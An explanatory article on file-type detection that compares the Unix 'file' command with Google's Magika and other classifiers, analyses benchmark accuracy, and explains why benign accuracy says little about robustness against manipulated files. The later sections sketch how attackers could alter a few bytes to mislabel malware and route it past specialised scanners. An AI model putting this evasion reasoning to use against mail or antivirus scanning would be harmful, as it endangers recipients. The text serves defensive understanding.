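# Accuracy on ordinary files and resistance to manipulation in file-type detection

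## What file-type detection does and who relies on it

File-type detection determines, from a file's bytes, which format a program should read it as, such as PDF, JavaScript, JPEG or Windows executable. Operating systems, web browsers, code editors, mail services and antivirus products do this, mostly out of the user's sight, because a program must identify a file's type before it can handle the file sensibly.

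A file saved without an extension might contain only 37 bytes of JavaScript, `function log(msg) {console.log(msg);}`. If a code editor's detector labels it "plain text", the editor doesn't colour the code or load its JavaScript plug-ins, and the programmer has to pick the language from a menu. Detectors can also mistake plain text for code. In *How to Make VS Code's Language Detection Sane (and Deterministic)*, the user jifengwu2k (2025) complained that Microsoft's editor VS Code kept identifying random notes as Groovy or Shell scripts, and fixed the problem with a list of settings typed in by hand.

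The same mistake can do much more harm in a mail scanner. Scripts can carry malware, and a mail service that identifies an attached script as plain text may never run its script scanner on it. The attachment then reaches the recipient with no wrong colour to reveal the mistake.

### Extensions, MIME types and magic bytes

A file is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, and nothing ensures that those bytes correctly indicate the file's type. People have invented several ways to label a file's type, and all of them help as long as everyone is honest and careful.

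A file extension, such as `.pdf` or `.js`, is part of a file's name, not its contents, so anyone can change it by renaming the file. What the extension means also depends on a table in the program that opens the file, which users can often edit. For example, VS Code's *Programming Languages* gives a one-line setting that makes the editor treat every file ending in `.myphp` as PHP.

A MIME type is a standardised label, such as `application/pdf`, that mail programs and web servers send with a file's contents. The sender chooses the label, so the receiver cannot assume it matches the contents. Even labels chosen in good faith can be inconsistent or wrong. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), Google's paper on the classifier of that name, describes problems that arose in reconciling the labels of several detection tools. XML has two valid MIME types, one tool changed its label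 for Windows executables between versions without notice, and the tools' databases contained typos such as `text/pyton`.

Magic bytes are better evidence because they are part of the file's contents. They are a fixed sequence of bytes, usually at the start of a file, that programs use to recognise its format. A PDF normally begins with `%PDF-` and a Windows executable with `MZ`. A text file can also begin with `MZ`, so the presence of those letters proves little, but their absence is good evidence that a file is not a Windows executable. Some formats share their opening bytes because, like Word's DOCX, Excel's XLSX and Android's APK, they are all ZIP archives. Source code usually has no magic bytes, and the line of JavaScript above has none. Fratantonio and colleagues add that extensions, MIME types and magic bytes can all be lost when someone copies or transmits a file's content, and that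 a sender can fake them to get past a ban on a file type.

### How the "file" command applies signature rules

The Unix command `file`, created at Bell Labs in 1973, is the oldest detector still in wide use. In the *UNIX Programmer's Manual* for the seventh edition of Unix, the bugs section of the *file(1)* page begins "It often makes mistakes" and mentions its tendency to identify command files as C programs. Ian Darwin rewrote the program from scratch in 1986–87, and most Linux and BSD systems include his version. Other programs can call its detection code through the libmagic library.

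According to the manual included with the FreeBSD operating system, `file` runs three sets of tests in a fixed order, and the first test that succeeds determines the result. Filesystem tests, which check for cases such as directories and empty files, come first, followed by magic tests and then language tests. The magic tests are the signature rules, which are handwritten tests for byte patterns that mark file types. According to the manual page *magic(4)*, each line of a rule has four parts: an offset (how many bytes into the file to look), the type of data to expect there, the value to compare it with, and a message to print if the comparison succeeds.

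The core of the PDF rule, in the July 2023 revision that FreeBSD (2023) distributes, comes to three such lines.

| Offset | Type of data | Test | What the program prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | string | equals `%PDF-` | "PDF document" |
| 5 | byte | always true | ", version" and the character found there |
| 7 | byte | always true | a full stop and the character found there |

Offsets count from zero. For a file that starts with `%PDF-1.7`, bytes 0 to 4 match the string, so the program prints "PDF document". Byte 5 is the character 1 and byte 7 is the character 7, which gives "PDF document, version 1.7". The program tries the second and third lines only if the first has matched. The rule also includes the MIME type `application/pdf`, for users who ask for that form of answer, and a routine that looks for `/Count` followed by digits to report the number of pages. The program checks little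 else, so it doesn't establish that the remaining bytes form a PDF that a reader could open.

Real files also deviate from the expected pattern, and someone then has to write another rule. The same rule file has separate entries for a PDF whose header follows a line break and for one whose header follows the three-byte mark that some programs put at the start of text. It also has a fallback that searches for the header at the first 1,024 positions. A user signing as mike (2023) reported in *PDF appendix allows header in first 1024 bytes; Magic looks in 256* that a United States appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, had begun to publish PDFs that broke the specification, and that `file` missed them because it stopped searching after 256 bytes. The court's software had put the header in an unusual place by accident, and the maintainers fixed the problem in `file` the same month.

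Text files are harder to identify than binary ones. When no binary pattern matches and the file looks like text, `file` works out the character encoding and then tries its text patterns. For programming languages, these patterns have to rely on telltale phrases. In an example from Fratantonio and colleagues, `file` identifies a short assignment as JavaScript when it has no spaces around the equals sign, but reports it as "ASCII text" when it has them.

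### What a trained classifier does instead

A file-type classifier learns from examples instead of following a list of rules. Its developers gather many files whose types they know, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until its answers match the known types as often as possible. Given a new file, the model takes in bytes as numbers and computes a score between 0 and 1 for every type it has learned. The scores add up to 1, so one can read them as probabilities. For the 37-byte script, they might be 0.93 for JavaScript, 0.04 for TypeScript and 0.03 for all other types combined (invented figures). A last step picks the type with the highest score.

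Magika is a file-type classifier that Google uses to sort files in Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing. Google released it as open source in February 2024 with the launch post *Magika* (2024). In November 2025, Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) introduced the first stable version, which recognises more than 200 file types.

The sample output on the project page for Google's *Magika* gives a small Python file the label `python`, the MIME type `text/x-python` and a score of 0.997. Fratantonio and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.80 was good enough for HTML but gave poor accuracy for PDF, so the score should not be read as the probability that the label is correct. They therefore set a separate threshold for each type. When no type meets its threshold, Magika returns a generic label such as "Unknown binary data".

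It matters whether a detector can decline to name a type. VS Code has guessed languages by default since 2021, including for files with no extension, using a model from the open-source project Guesslang (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021). Guesslang knows 54 kinds of text and has no "unknown" verdict, so it has to label even a shopping list as one of them. This is probably also why one user's notes were labelled as Groovy. Fratantonio and colleagues note that VS Code's developers ran into this problem and added handwritten corrections that penalise the types the model most often guesses wrongly.

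A maintainer who wonders why `file` called something a PDF can find the line responsible and change it. A classifier's decision depends on all its parameters at once, so fixing a mistake usually means adding examples and retraining. The advantage of a classifier is that nobody has to work out by hand what distinguishes JavaScript from TypeScript.

### When the label chooses the scanner

The harm a wrong label does depends on how the label is used. Apache Tika, an open-source toolkit for extracting text and metadata from documents, can call Magika. By default, according to Tika's *Class MagikaDetector* page, it only records Magika's label and relies on its other detectors to decide the file type. VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products, displays Magika's label next to those of other tools. A wrong label on VirusTotal misleads a human reader at worst, unless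 something else acts on it.

In Gmail something does. The mail service uses file types to enforce bans, for instance on executable attachments, and it uses them for routing, which means choosing by the detected file type which specialised scanner examines a file. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, describe the arrangement as three stages:

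1. A quick signature scan compares the attachment with obvious features of known malware.
2. If that scan finds nothing, a router determines the file type and sends the file to one or more specialised scanners.
3. The specialised scanner, built for malware in PDFs, say, or in JavaScript, does the slow and thorough work.

Running thorough scanners on every attachment would take too much time and money for a service that handles hundreds of billions of files a week. The middle stage lets the service send each scanner only the file types it can analyze.

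If the 37-byte script contained new malicious code, the quick scan would pass it because there would be no known pattern to match. The JavaScript scanner would have a fair chance of catching it, but only if the router labeled the file JavaScript. If the router labeled it plain text, the file would go to a different scanner or to none. Another scanner might still catch a mislabeled file, and Gmail also runs older type detectors beside Magika. But Nasr and colleagues report that for the file types on which Magika did better, Gmail had in effect come to depend on it.

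File-type detection is a security matter because the sender of an attachment has some influence over which scanner examines it. The sender writes the bytes, the bytes determine the label, and the label determines the scanner. An attacker who finds it hard to write malware that gets past a specialized scanner may find it easier to keep the file away from that scanner.

Routing errors also do harm when no one is trying to cause them, so better labels improve safety on their own. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that Magika sends Microsoft Office malware scanners several million files a day that would have gone unscanned if they had been routed by other detection systems or by file extension.

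### Measuring a detector, and two things to measure

Showing that one detector labels files more accurately than another requires a count. Suppose a test collection contains 48 JavaScript files among many files of other types, and a detector labels 40 files as JavaScript, 36 of them correctly.

Precision is the share of the detector's "JavaScript" labels that are correct: 36 out of 40, or 0.90. Recall is the share of the actual JavaScript files that it found: 36 out of 48, or 0.75. The F1 score combines them as their harmonic mean:

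F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / (0.90 + 0.75) ≈ 0.82

The F1 score uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A detector that is always right when it labels a file JavaScript, but finds only one script in ten, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Its F1 score is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55. In the mail scanner, the 12 scripts that the detector missed never reach the JavaScript scanner. The 4 files it wrongly called JavaScript take up that scanner's time and also count as misses for their true types. Fratantonio and colleagues compute an F1 score for each file type and then average the scores.

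If the files in the collection are ordinary, a count like this measures benign accuracy, which is how often a detector is right on files that nobody altered to deceive it. Robustness is how well a detector keeps giving correct answers when someone alters files to cause errors, within stated limits. For example, the limits might cap the number of bytes an attacker can change and require that an altered script still run. Without limits, a robustness figure would mean little, because an attacker could turn the file into one of another type, and a different label would then be correct.

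The appeals court's PDFs and the spaces around the equals sign, though awkward, belong under benign accuracy because they reflect natural differences between people and programs. Fratantonio and colleagues use the word "robustness" when discussing the spaces, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether a writer has measured benign accuracy or resistance to manipulation.

The Magika paper warns that attackers may be able to evade the classifier, and that making it resist them would need significant work. A reader of Google's launch post might still reasonably conclude that a more accurate detector is also harder to fool, because the post mentions attackers who constantly try to confuse detectors as part of the difficulty Magika was to address. Nasr and colleagues credit Magika with better accuracy than `file` on benign files of some types, but note that its developers did not design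 it for robustness. Does better accuracy on ordinary files also make a detector more resistant to manipulation?

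## Measuring accuracy on ordinary files

The evidence that Magika is more accurate than `file` comes mainly from one benchmark, in which Fratantonio and colleagues ran Magika and four older tools on a collection of files of known type. How well Magika's score indicates its accuracy on other files, including those made to deceive it, depends on which files were in the collection and where their labels came from.

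### How Google built the benchmark

The researchers started with the 50 most common file extensions on GitHub, where programmers publish source code, and the 50 most common on VirusTotal, whose uploads include archives, executables and office documents. They then added extensions that at least one of them thought critical for a first release, which brought the total to 128. They merged these into 113 file types, 70 binary and 43 text. For example, they treated `.jpg` and `.jpeg` as one type, and `.exe` and `.dll` as another.

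For each type they drew a random sample of files with a matching extension. A matching extension wasn't enough, and each file also had to pass some checks:

- It had to contain at least 16 bytes.
- If binary, it had to have the magic bytes that its type requires. A file named `.exe` had to start with `MZ`, for example.
- If text, it had to contain only text characters.
- If it came from VirusTotal, no antivirus engine could have flagged it as malicious.

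The researchers left out flagged files because malware is more likely to have a disguised type, which would have made the labels less reliable. This is sensible, but it also removes the files most likely to come from people trying to fool a detector.

They deliberately did not check the labels with existing detectors. Requiring all the tools to agree would have kept only the easy files, and trusting one tool would have copied its mistakes into the labels. As a result, the labels for text files depend on little more than the extension, so a `.txt` file full of shell commands passes every check as plain text.

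The collection also includes artificial files made of random bytes, labelled "unknown", and of random text characters, labelled as plain text. They give the model a label to assign when a file belongs to none of the types it has learned. Adding them improved accuracy by less than 0.05%, but the researchers kept them because they did no harm.

The finished collection holds 26.5 million files. A random split put about 24 million into a training set and 1.2 million into a validation set, which the researchers used to choose the model's settings. The remaining 1.2 million, about 10,000 per type, became the test set. Training did not include the test files, so the model could not have memorised their labels. But the test files come from the same two sites as the training files and passed the same checks. A random split can also put files from one GitHub project in both the training and test sets.

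Fratantonio and colleagues also divided the test set into ten random parts and found an average accuracy of 99.19% ± 0.03, so chance in selecting the test files hardly affected the score. This experiment can't detect a bias shared by all ten parts, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their files may be mislabelled and that the set may not represent other settings.

### From bytes to a label

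Magika reads only a small part of each file. The steps below describe the first published model. Nasr and colleagues note that newer versions have a slightly different architecture.

1. **Reading.** The program ignores any white space at the very beginning and end of the file, then takes 512 bytes each from the start, the middle and the end. If the file is too short, the number 256, which no byte can have, fills the empty places, so the model always receives 1,536 numbers.
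2. **Embedding.** A first layer replaces each number with a list of 128 numbers, which the model learned during training. This lets the model treat bytes according to how they behave in files, where the raw values would only tell it that 65 is close to 66.
3. **Chunking.** The model joins every four neighbouring bytes into one chunk. That makes 384 chunks, each described by 4 × 128 = 512 numbers.
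4. **Dense layers.** Two further layers reduce each chunk to 256 numbers. In a dense layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, passed through a fixed curve. One of the outputs might come to be high for chunks such as `func`, which is common in JavaScript.
5. **Pooling.** For each of the 256 outputs, the model keeps only the highest value found in any of the 384 chunks. It now has 256 numbers for the whole file, and has discarded which chunk each came from.
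6. **Softmax.** A last layer computes one number z for each of the 113 types, and the softmax function turns these into scores that add up to 1: the score for type i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all types j.
7. **Threshold.** Magika returns the highest-scoring type among those that meet their own thresholds. Failing that, the generic label is one for text or one for binary data, depending on which kind of type scored highest.

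Magika therefore reads about 1.5% of a 100,000-byte file. Fratantonio and colleagues decided against using more or longer samples because of the extra time and memory. Because the amount of input is fixed, the model takes the same time for a large file as for a small one.

Magika's developers used the validation files to choose the threshold for each type that gave the highest recall while meeting a required precision of 99%. Suppose the threshold for JavaScript is 0.75, and a short script scores 0.60 for JavaScript and falls below the threshold for every other type (invented figures). Magika then returns the generic text label, even though its best guess was right. This counts as a miss for JavaScript, but the file doesn't go to a scanner built for another language.

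Very short files are the most prone to this. Accuracy stayed above 99% for most file sizes but dropped slightly for files under about 100 bytes, where the researchers found that Magika had mostly fallen back on generic labels when it made errors. The 37-byte script from the previous section is in this range, but Magika identifies it correctly in an example on Google's project page.

Training took just under a week on one computer with a single consumer graphics card. After one pass through the data, 10,000 training files per type were enough for an average F1 score above 99% on binary types, but text types needed more files.

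### Results by tool

Fratantonio and colleagues compared Magika with four other tools. They ran `file` both in its ordinary mode and with the option that prints MIME types. The others were Guesslang, ExifTool, which began as a program for images, and TrID, which uses signature rules for a wide range of types. The researchers wrote rules to translate the tools' labels into the study's 113 types, adding more until the rules covered 99% of the outputs.

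Magika's average F1 score was 99%. The best existing tool, `file` with the MIME option, reached 88% on the types it supports. The size of the gain depends on which types enter the average:

| Types in the average | Best older tool | Its F1 score | Magika's F1 score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, supported by the tool | `file` (MIME) | 96% | 100% | 4 |
| Text, supported by the tool | Guesslang | 77% | 99% | 22 |
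| All kinds, supported by the tool | `file` (MIME) | 88% | 99% | 12 |
| Binary, whole benchmark | TrID | 91% | 100% | 9 |
| Text, whole benchmark | Guesslang | 52% | 99% | 47 |
| All kinds, whole benchmark | `file` | 72% | 99% | 27 |

The gains come from unrounded scores, so they can differ by a point from gains calculated from the printed percentages. The paper's tables and introduction both give a text gain of 22 points, but its conclusion gives 12, which is the overall gain.

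The researchers counted a type as supported if the tool gave that label to at least one file in the benchmark. The averages in the upper half of the table exclude unsupported types, while those in the lower half include them as zeros. Guesslang, for example, supports 29 of the 43 text types and averages 77% on them, so its average over all 43 is 77 × 29 / 43, or about 52%.

So the lower half measures both how well a tool recognises a type and how many of the benchmark's types it supports. Magika supports all 113 because its developers drew up the list and trained it on every one. `file` also has rules for formats that are not on the list, such as the saved games of particular video games, but these don't raise its score. The gain of 12 points is the fairer measure of accuracy. The gain of 27 still matters to someone who needs exactly these types and would otherwise have no detector for some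 of them, such as Rust source code, which `file` never identified.

### Where the gain lies

The averages hide large differences between types. In this selection, the column for `file` gives the better of its two modes.

| File type | `file` | Best older tool | Magika | Gain over best tool, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INI (configuration files) | 2% | 46% (TrID) | 98% | 52 |
| VBA (Office macro code) | not supported | 51% (Guesslang) | 99% | 49 |
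| XML | 31% | 64% (TrID) | 99% | 35 |
| ZIP | 56% | 77% (TrID) | 99% | 21 |
| JavaScript | 81% | 88% (Guesslang) | 99% | 12 |
| PowerShell (Windows scripts) | 1% | 91% (Guesslang) | 99% | 8 |
| PDF | 100% | 100% (several) | 100% | 0 |
| PNG | 100% | 100% (several) | 100% | 0 |
| Windows executable | 100% | 100% (several) | 100% | 0 |
| DOC (older Word files) | 100% | 100% (`file`) | 99% | −1 |

Magika's advantage is largest on formats that lack distinctive magic bytes, such as text formats. PDF, PNG and Windows executables all have such bytes, and both `file` and Magika had perfect scores on them, rounded to the nearest per cent. Magika also did better on several ZIP-based formats, such as APK and Java's JAR. The older tools mostly have to unpack these files before applying their rules, while Magika tells them apart from the raw bytes.

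Magika's measured gain depends heavily on which tool it is compared with and which options that tool uses. On PowerShell, the gain is 8 points over Guesslang but 98 over `file`, and a mail service that used only `file` would have missed almost every PowerShell script in this test. On DOC, `file` scores 100% with the MIME option and 1% without it, probably because its ordinary description names the container that old Word, Excel and PowerPoint files share. A comparison that left out the MIME option could have credited Magika with a 98-point gain that the option also provides.

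Magika scores lowest on plain text (84%), Markdown (92%) and HTML (94%). Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels in the test data, since many of these files can be told apart only by their extension.

### Speed

`file` is much faster than Magika. The researchers timed every tool on 1,130 files, ten of each type, using one processor core. When they gave each tool all the files at once, `file` took 0.75 milliseconds per file and Magika took 5.77. At those rates, a million files would take about 12 minutes with `file` and about an hour and a half with Magika. When they restarted the tool for every file, `file` took 5.36 milliseconds per file. Magika took 86.73 because it has to load its model each time.

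Among the other tools, only ExifTool came close to Magika on the batch, at 6.36 milliseconds, while Guesslang took more than 300. Spreading the batch over eight cores cut Magika's time to 1.39 milliseconds. For a large service, the difference in speed between Magika and `file` affects cost but is unlikely to rule out using Magika.

### Reweighting the scores to a mail service's traffic

The benchmark gives every type equal weight, so ISO disk images count as much as PDFs. This prevents a detector from getting a high score by doing well on a few common types, but no real service receives files in these proportions. Fratantonio and colleagues advise users to weight each type's score by how often that type occurs in their own traffic.

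Suppose a mail service receives the following mix of attachments. The mix is invented, but the F1 scores come from the benchmark, with `file` in MIME mode.

| File type | Attachments per 1,000 | `file` | Magika |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | 450 | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| PNG | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| DOCX | 80 | 99% | 99% |
| XLSX | 50 | 100% | 99% |
| ZIP | 30 | 56% | 99% |
| HTML | 20 | 58% | 94% |
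| CSV | 15 | 75% | 99% |
| JavaScript | 5 | 81% | 99% |

If all nine types count equally, `file` averages 85.4% and Magika 98.8%, a gap of 13.3 points before rounding. Weighting each score by the type's share of attachments raises the averages to 97.3% for `file` and 99.7% for Magika, and narrows the gap to 2.4 points. Four-fifths of the attachments are PDFs and images, on which the two tools tie. More than half of the remaining gap comes from ZIP files.

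This calculation is only a rough guide, because an F1 score depends partly on precision, which changes with the mix of files. Google's model card for the first released model, which lists results for each file type, reports a recall of 99.13% and a precision of 99.03% for JavaScript. The recall figure also applies to other traffic, provided the scripts there resemble those in the benchmark. If 500 of 100,000 attachments were JavaScript files, Magika would find about 496 of them. But if it also labelled one in 2,000 of the other 99,500 files as JavaScript (a made-up rate for illustration), there would be about 50 false labels, and precision would be 496 / 546, or about 91%.

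The choice of detector can still matter when the gap is smaller. JavaScript contributes less than a tenth of a point to the 2.4, yet one unscanned script could do more damage than many mislabelled spreadsheets. A mail service would do better to look at recall for the file types that carry malware. Nasr and colleagues quote Google as sending 11% more files to its document scanners, but this and Google's other production figures likewise reflect its own traffic.

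### Magika 1.0 and the current claims

The benchmark tested a model that could identify 113 file types. Magika 1.0, released in November 2025, identifies roughly twice as many and separates some types that the first model grouped together, such as C and C++, or JavaScript and TypeScript. Its training data had grown to more than three terabytes uncompressed.

Google could not find thousands of real files for rare formats, so it used its language model Gemini to translate existing code and other structured files from one format into another, and trained Magika on the output. This may well help with rare types, but files written by a language model could be tidier than those people produce. In its announcement, Google doesn't give separate results for real and synthetic files, and it claims better accuracy on code and configuration files without giving a figure.

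Google's project page reports training and evaluation on about 100 million files, average precision and recall of about 99% on Google's own test set, and a processing time of about 5 milliseconds per file on one processor core. Users can now also choose how strict Magika's labeling is, from accepting only high-confidence labels to always taking its best guess. The 99% looks like the figure from the original paper, but the list of types and the files have both changed, so the similarity doesn't show that accuracy has stayed the same.

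Google also rewrote the program in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and advertises the new command-line tool as built for "maximum speed and security". Memory errors matter in a program that opens files from strangers, because a malformed file could trigger one and crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. Rust does not prevent wrong labels. According to a user comment quoted in InfoQ's *Magika 1.0*, the model itself still runs in C++, so Rust does not protect the whole program.

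### The same classifier on other test files

Other researchers have since tested Magika on files that Google didn't choose, and its scores were lower. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (Nandan, Brautbar and Raff, 2026) presents Labeler, a classifier from the security company CrowdStrike that handles only text files. On the paper's test set, Labeler had an average F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for Magika 1.0.1.

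Labeler works on words and symbols, whereas Magika works on bytes. It takes up to four kilobytes from each end of a file, and a small program splits the text into pieces, so that `camelPart` becomes `camel` and `part`. The program keeps punctuation, which tools for ordinary prose often discard but which helps identify programming languages. Each of the 4,096 most frequent pieces has a number, and a neural network uses the first 512 pieces of each extract to predict the file's type. If no type scores at least 0.5, Labeler returns "unknown", which happened for 0.8% of the test files.

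Labeler's model is 28% smaller than Magika's. On the same laptop, Nandan and colleagues measured 1.05 milliseconds per file for Labeler and 3.85 for Magika. They timed both on random bytes instead of real files and limited only Labeler to one core, so Labeler is probably faster, but the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

The training and test files both came from The Stack, a public collection of open-source code, about 9.75 million files in all. Labeler covers 54 types, some of which group related languages, and the researchers translated Magika's answers into the same groups. Four of the types are unknown to Magika, and its average appears to leave these out. Its individual scores differ strikingly from those in Google's benchmark:

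| File type | Magika's F1 score in Google's benchmark | Magika's F1 score in CrowdStrike's test |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 99% | 97% |
| PowerShell | 99% | 96% |
| XML | 99% | 89% |
| CSV | 99% | 84% |
| Perl | 99% | 81% |
| HTML | 94% | 63% |
| ASP (web server pages) | 99% | 49% |
| Plain text | 84% | 31% |

The two tests used different versions of Magika, which may explain some of the difference, but Google probably did not make its classifier so much worse at HTML. The files and their labels are the more likely cause. Nandan and colleagues found, for instance, that `.txt` files from GitHub projects often contain code or configuration settings, and Labeler also did badly on them, with an F1 score of 0.79.

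A test that took its answers from `file` shows even more clearly how much labels alone can change a score. *MimeLens* (Bommarito, 2026) introduces a classifier for file fragments and compares it with Magika 1.1 on 1,024 ordinary files labelled by libmagic, the detection library behind `file`. Magika gave the expected label for 65% of them. After Bommarito matched up labels that differed only in name, such as two MIME types for Python, Magika scored 72% and MimeLens 83%.

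By these labels, Magika recognised every Perl and PHP file but only 4% of the C files. In Google's benchmark, its F1 score on C was 99%, compared with 59% for `file`. When libmagic mislabels a C file, a detector that identifies it correctly is marked wrong. Bommarito describes the result as a measure of how closely each classifier matches libmagic and makes no claim about which is more accurate. The list of equivalent names also came from Magika's most frequent mismatches on the same files, so 72% isn't a reliable measure of Magika's general accuracy.

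In all three comparisons, the winning tool had been trained on files from the same collection as the test files. This was true of Magika in Google's benchmark and Labeler in CrowdStrike's, while MimeLens had its last layer trained on other files from the test collection, with libmagic's labels. This is normal practice and doesn't make the results wrong, but the losing tools had not been fitted to the collection in this way. Someone with different files should expect a smaller margin than the one reported, and would learn more by testing the tools on a few thousand of their own files, labelled by hand.

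None of these publications reports a test on files that someone had altered to deceive the classifier. Google's model card lists only one limitation, which is that Magika returns a single label even for a polyglot, a file that is valid as two or more types at once. Nandan and colleagues call signature tools inappropriate for security because an attacker can easily change the magic bytes, but they give no results for Labeler under attack. Google's researchers tested Magika on altered files in a separate paper by Nasr and colleagues.

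## Why the score does not carry over to manipulated files

Magika's 99% accuracy is an average over files that people made for their own purposes. An attacker starts with the file they want to deliver, tries out changes, and sends a version that the detector gets wrong. They need only one such version, and the error rate on ordinary files doesn't measure how hard it is to find.

### Average error and worst-case error

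Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give a formula for each of these quantities. Adapted to files, with every mistake counting as 1, the formulas are:

Average error = E [ wrong(f(x), y) ]

Worst-case error = E [ max of wrong(f(x′), y) over all x′ in P(x) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is a file and y is its true type.
- f(x) is the label that the detector gives to x.
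- wrong(f(x), y) is 1 if the label differs from the true type, and 0 if they match.
- E is the average over files drawn from a distribution, which is the mix of files the detector is meant to handle. In practice a test set stands in for it.
- P(x) is the set of files that the attacker may turn x into, and x′ is any one of them.
- max is the highest value in that set, so it equals 1 if even one permitted version fools the detector.

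Benign accuracy is 1 minus the average error. Robust accuracy, which puts a number on robustness, is 1 minus the worst-case error.

The tester has to decide what P(x) contains. It might be every version of x that differs in at most ten bytes and still opens and works as its original type. Ten bytes is then the byte budget, and changes that keep the file working are called format-preserving. The set has to depend on the file because an attacker can freely rewrite a comment in a script, but a PDF reader may reject a PDF with a damaged header. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of the formula in which the set also depends on the input.

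An attacker can always send a file unchanged, so it is reasonable to include x itself in P(x). The maximum for each file is then at least wrong(f(x), y), and averaging over all files preserves this inequality. The worst-case error is therefore at least as large as the average error.

The average error sets no useful upper limit on the worst-case error. For example, a detector might label every script correctly except those containing the word "zebrafinch", which it labels "JPEG". If no ordinary script contains this word, the average error on scripts is 0%, and no test on ordinary scripts, however large, would reveal the problem. But an attacker who may add a comment can put the word in any script, so the worst-case error is 100%.

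One can also split the worst-case error into two parts. Let s be the share of correctly labelled files that the attacker can turn into errors:

Worst-case error = average error + (1 − average error) × s

With an average error of 1% and s at 90%, the worst-case error is 90.1%. Halving the average error to 0.5% at the same s lowers the worst-case error only to 90.05%. For a detector that is already right 99% of the time, the worst-case error depends almost entirely on s, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

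According to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), computing a neural network's exact robust accuracy is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every network, and even good approximations are hard to get. Testers therefore search for harmful changes. Finding one proves that the detector fails on that file, but if a search finds none, a better search still might. The attack success rate, the share of test files that the detector gets wrong after the attacker's changes, is thus a lower limit on the worst-case error.

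### Three detectors and two sets of images

Suppose a tester runs three detectors on 1,000 attachments, first unaltered and then after an attacker has changed each one within the same limits.

| Detector | Errors on unaltered files | Correct answers the attacker can overturn | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| B | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| C | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Detector A makes a quarter as many errors as B on ordinary files, but more than four times as many on manipulated ones. This could happen if A relied on features such as indentation and common variable names, which help with unusual files but which a sender can change freely. B might use only structure that a file needs to work. A buyer who compared only accuracy on ordinary files would choose A.

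Detector C outperforms the other two on both measures. Its developers might have found structural features that B missed, which would help with ordinary files and make the detector harder to fool. So neither higher benign accuracy nor greater robustness implies the other, but a detector can have both.

Both patterns occur in real experiments on images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained networks in the ordinary way and with several methods meant to make them robust. One method, TRADES, penalises a network during training when small changes to an image cause large changes in the network's output. The table gives results for the strongest TRADES setting on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

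| Images | Training | Errors on unaltered images | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.49% | 13.99% |
| MNIST | TRADES | 0.41% | 1.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 6.19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 15.54% | 51.42% |

TRADES reduced both ordinary errors and errors under attack on the digits, but on the photographs it roughly halved errors under attack while more than doubling ordinary ones. With a smaller network, the same setting also raised ordinary errors on the digits, from 0.80% to 2.46%, although errors under attack fell from about 40% to 6%. The figures under attack come from a search of only ten steps, so a stronger search might find more errors.

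It also matters whether "robust" means that a detector's answer stays the same or that it stays right. A detector that labels every file "PDF" never changes its answer, but it is wrong on every other type of file. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives simple examples in which a more accurate model is right less often on disturbed inputs. In an invented case with only two file types, random damage flips the detector's answer on 60% of files. If the detector was right on 900 of 1,000 files before the damage, 360 of those answers stay right and 60 of the 100 wrong ones become right, for a total of 420. If it was right on 990, the total is only 396 + 6 = 402.

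An attacker who can send a file unchanged has no reason to turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the totals would be 360 and 396, and the more accurate detector would do slightly better. Tests with random damage and tests with deliberate attacks can therefore favour different detectors.

### How five small changes overturn a confident answer

Changing a few bytes can be enough to change a detector's output because their effects add up. For example, a toy detector might classify files as JavaScript or plain text by adding up a weight for each byte. It outputs "JavaScript" if the total, called the margin, is above zero. A model that only adds up weights like this is linear.

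A script has a margin of 6. An attacker knows some bytes they can change without breaking the script, and each change lowers the margin by 1.5. With two file types, softmax turns a margin m into a JavaScript score of 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

| Bytes changed | Margin | Score for JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.500 |
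| 5 | −1.5 | 0.182 |

Four changes produce a tie, and a fifth makes the detector give the wrong label. In general, the attacker needs more changes than the margin divided by the effect of one change, which here is 6 / 1.5 = 4. If the detector requires a score of 0.75 before it answers "JavaScript", four changes are enough to make it fall back on a generic text label. This does the same harm as a wrong label if a mail service sends only files labelled JavaScript to its JavaScript scanner.

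The original score of 0.998 indicates how far the margin is from zero, but not how far one byte can move it. Benign accuracy is even less informative, because the script counts as one correct answer whether its margin is 6 or 0.06.

Random changes wouldn't reveal the weakness either. Suppose the detector reads 1,536 bytes, as Magika does, and only 20 of them have the effect described, while changing the others does nothing. Five bytes picked at random would all be among those 20 about once in 4.6 billion tries. An attacker with the model's parameters can work out which 20 they are.

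Magika isn't linear, because its dense layers and pooling step make a byte's effect on the scores depend on its neighbours and on the rest of the file. But the effects of several changes can still add up, and an attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes would move the scores most, make one, and then recalculate.

### What the developers did and did not design for

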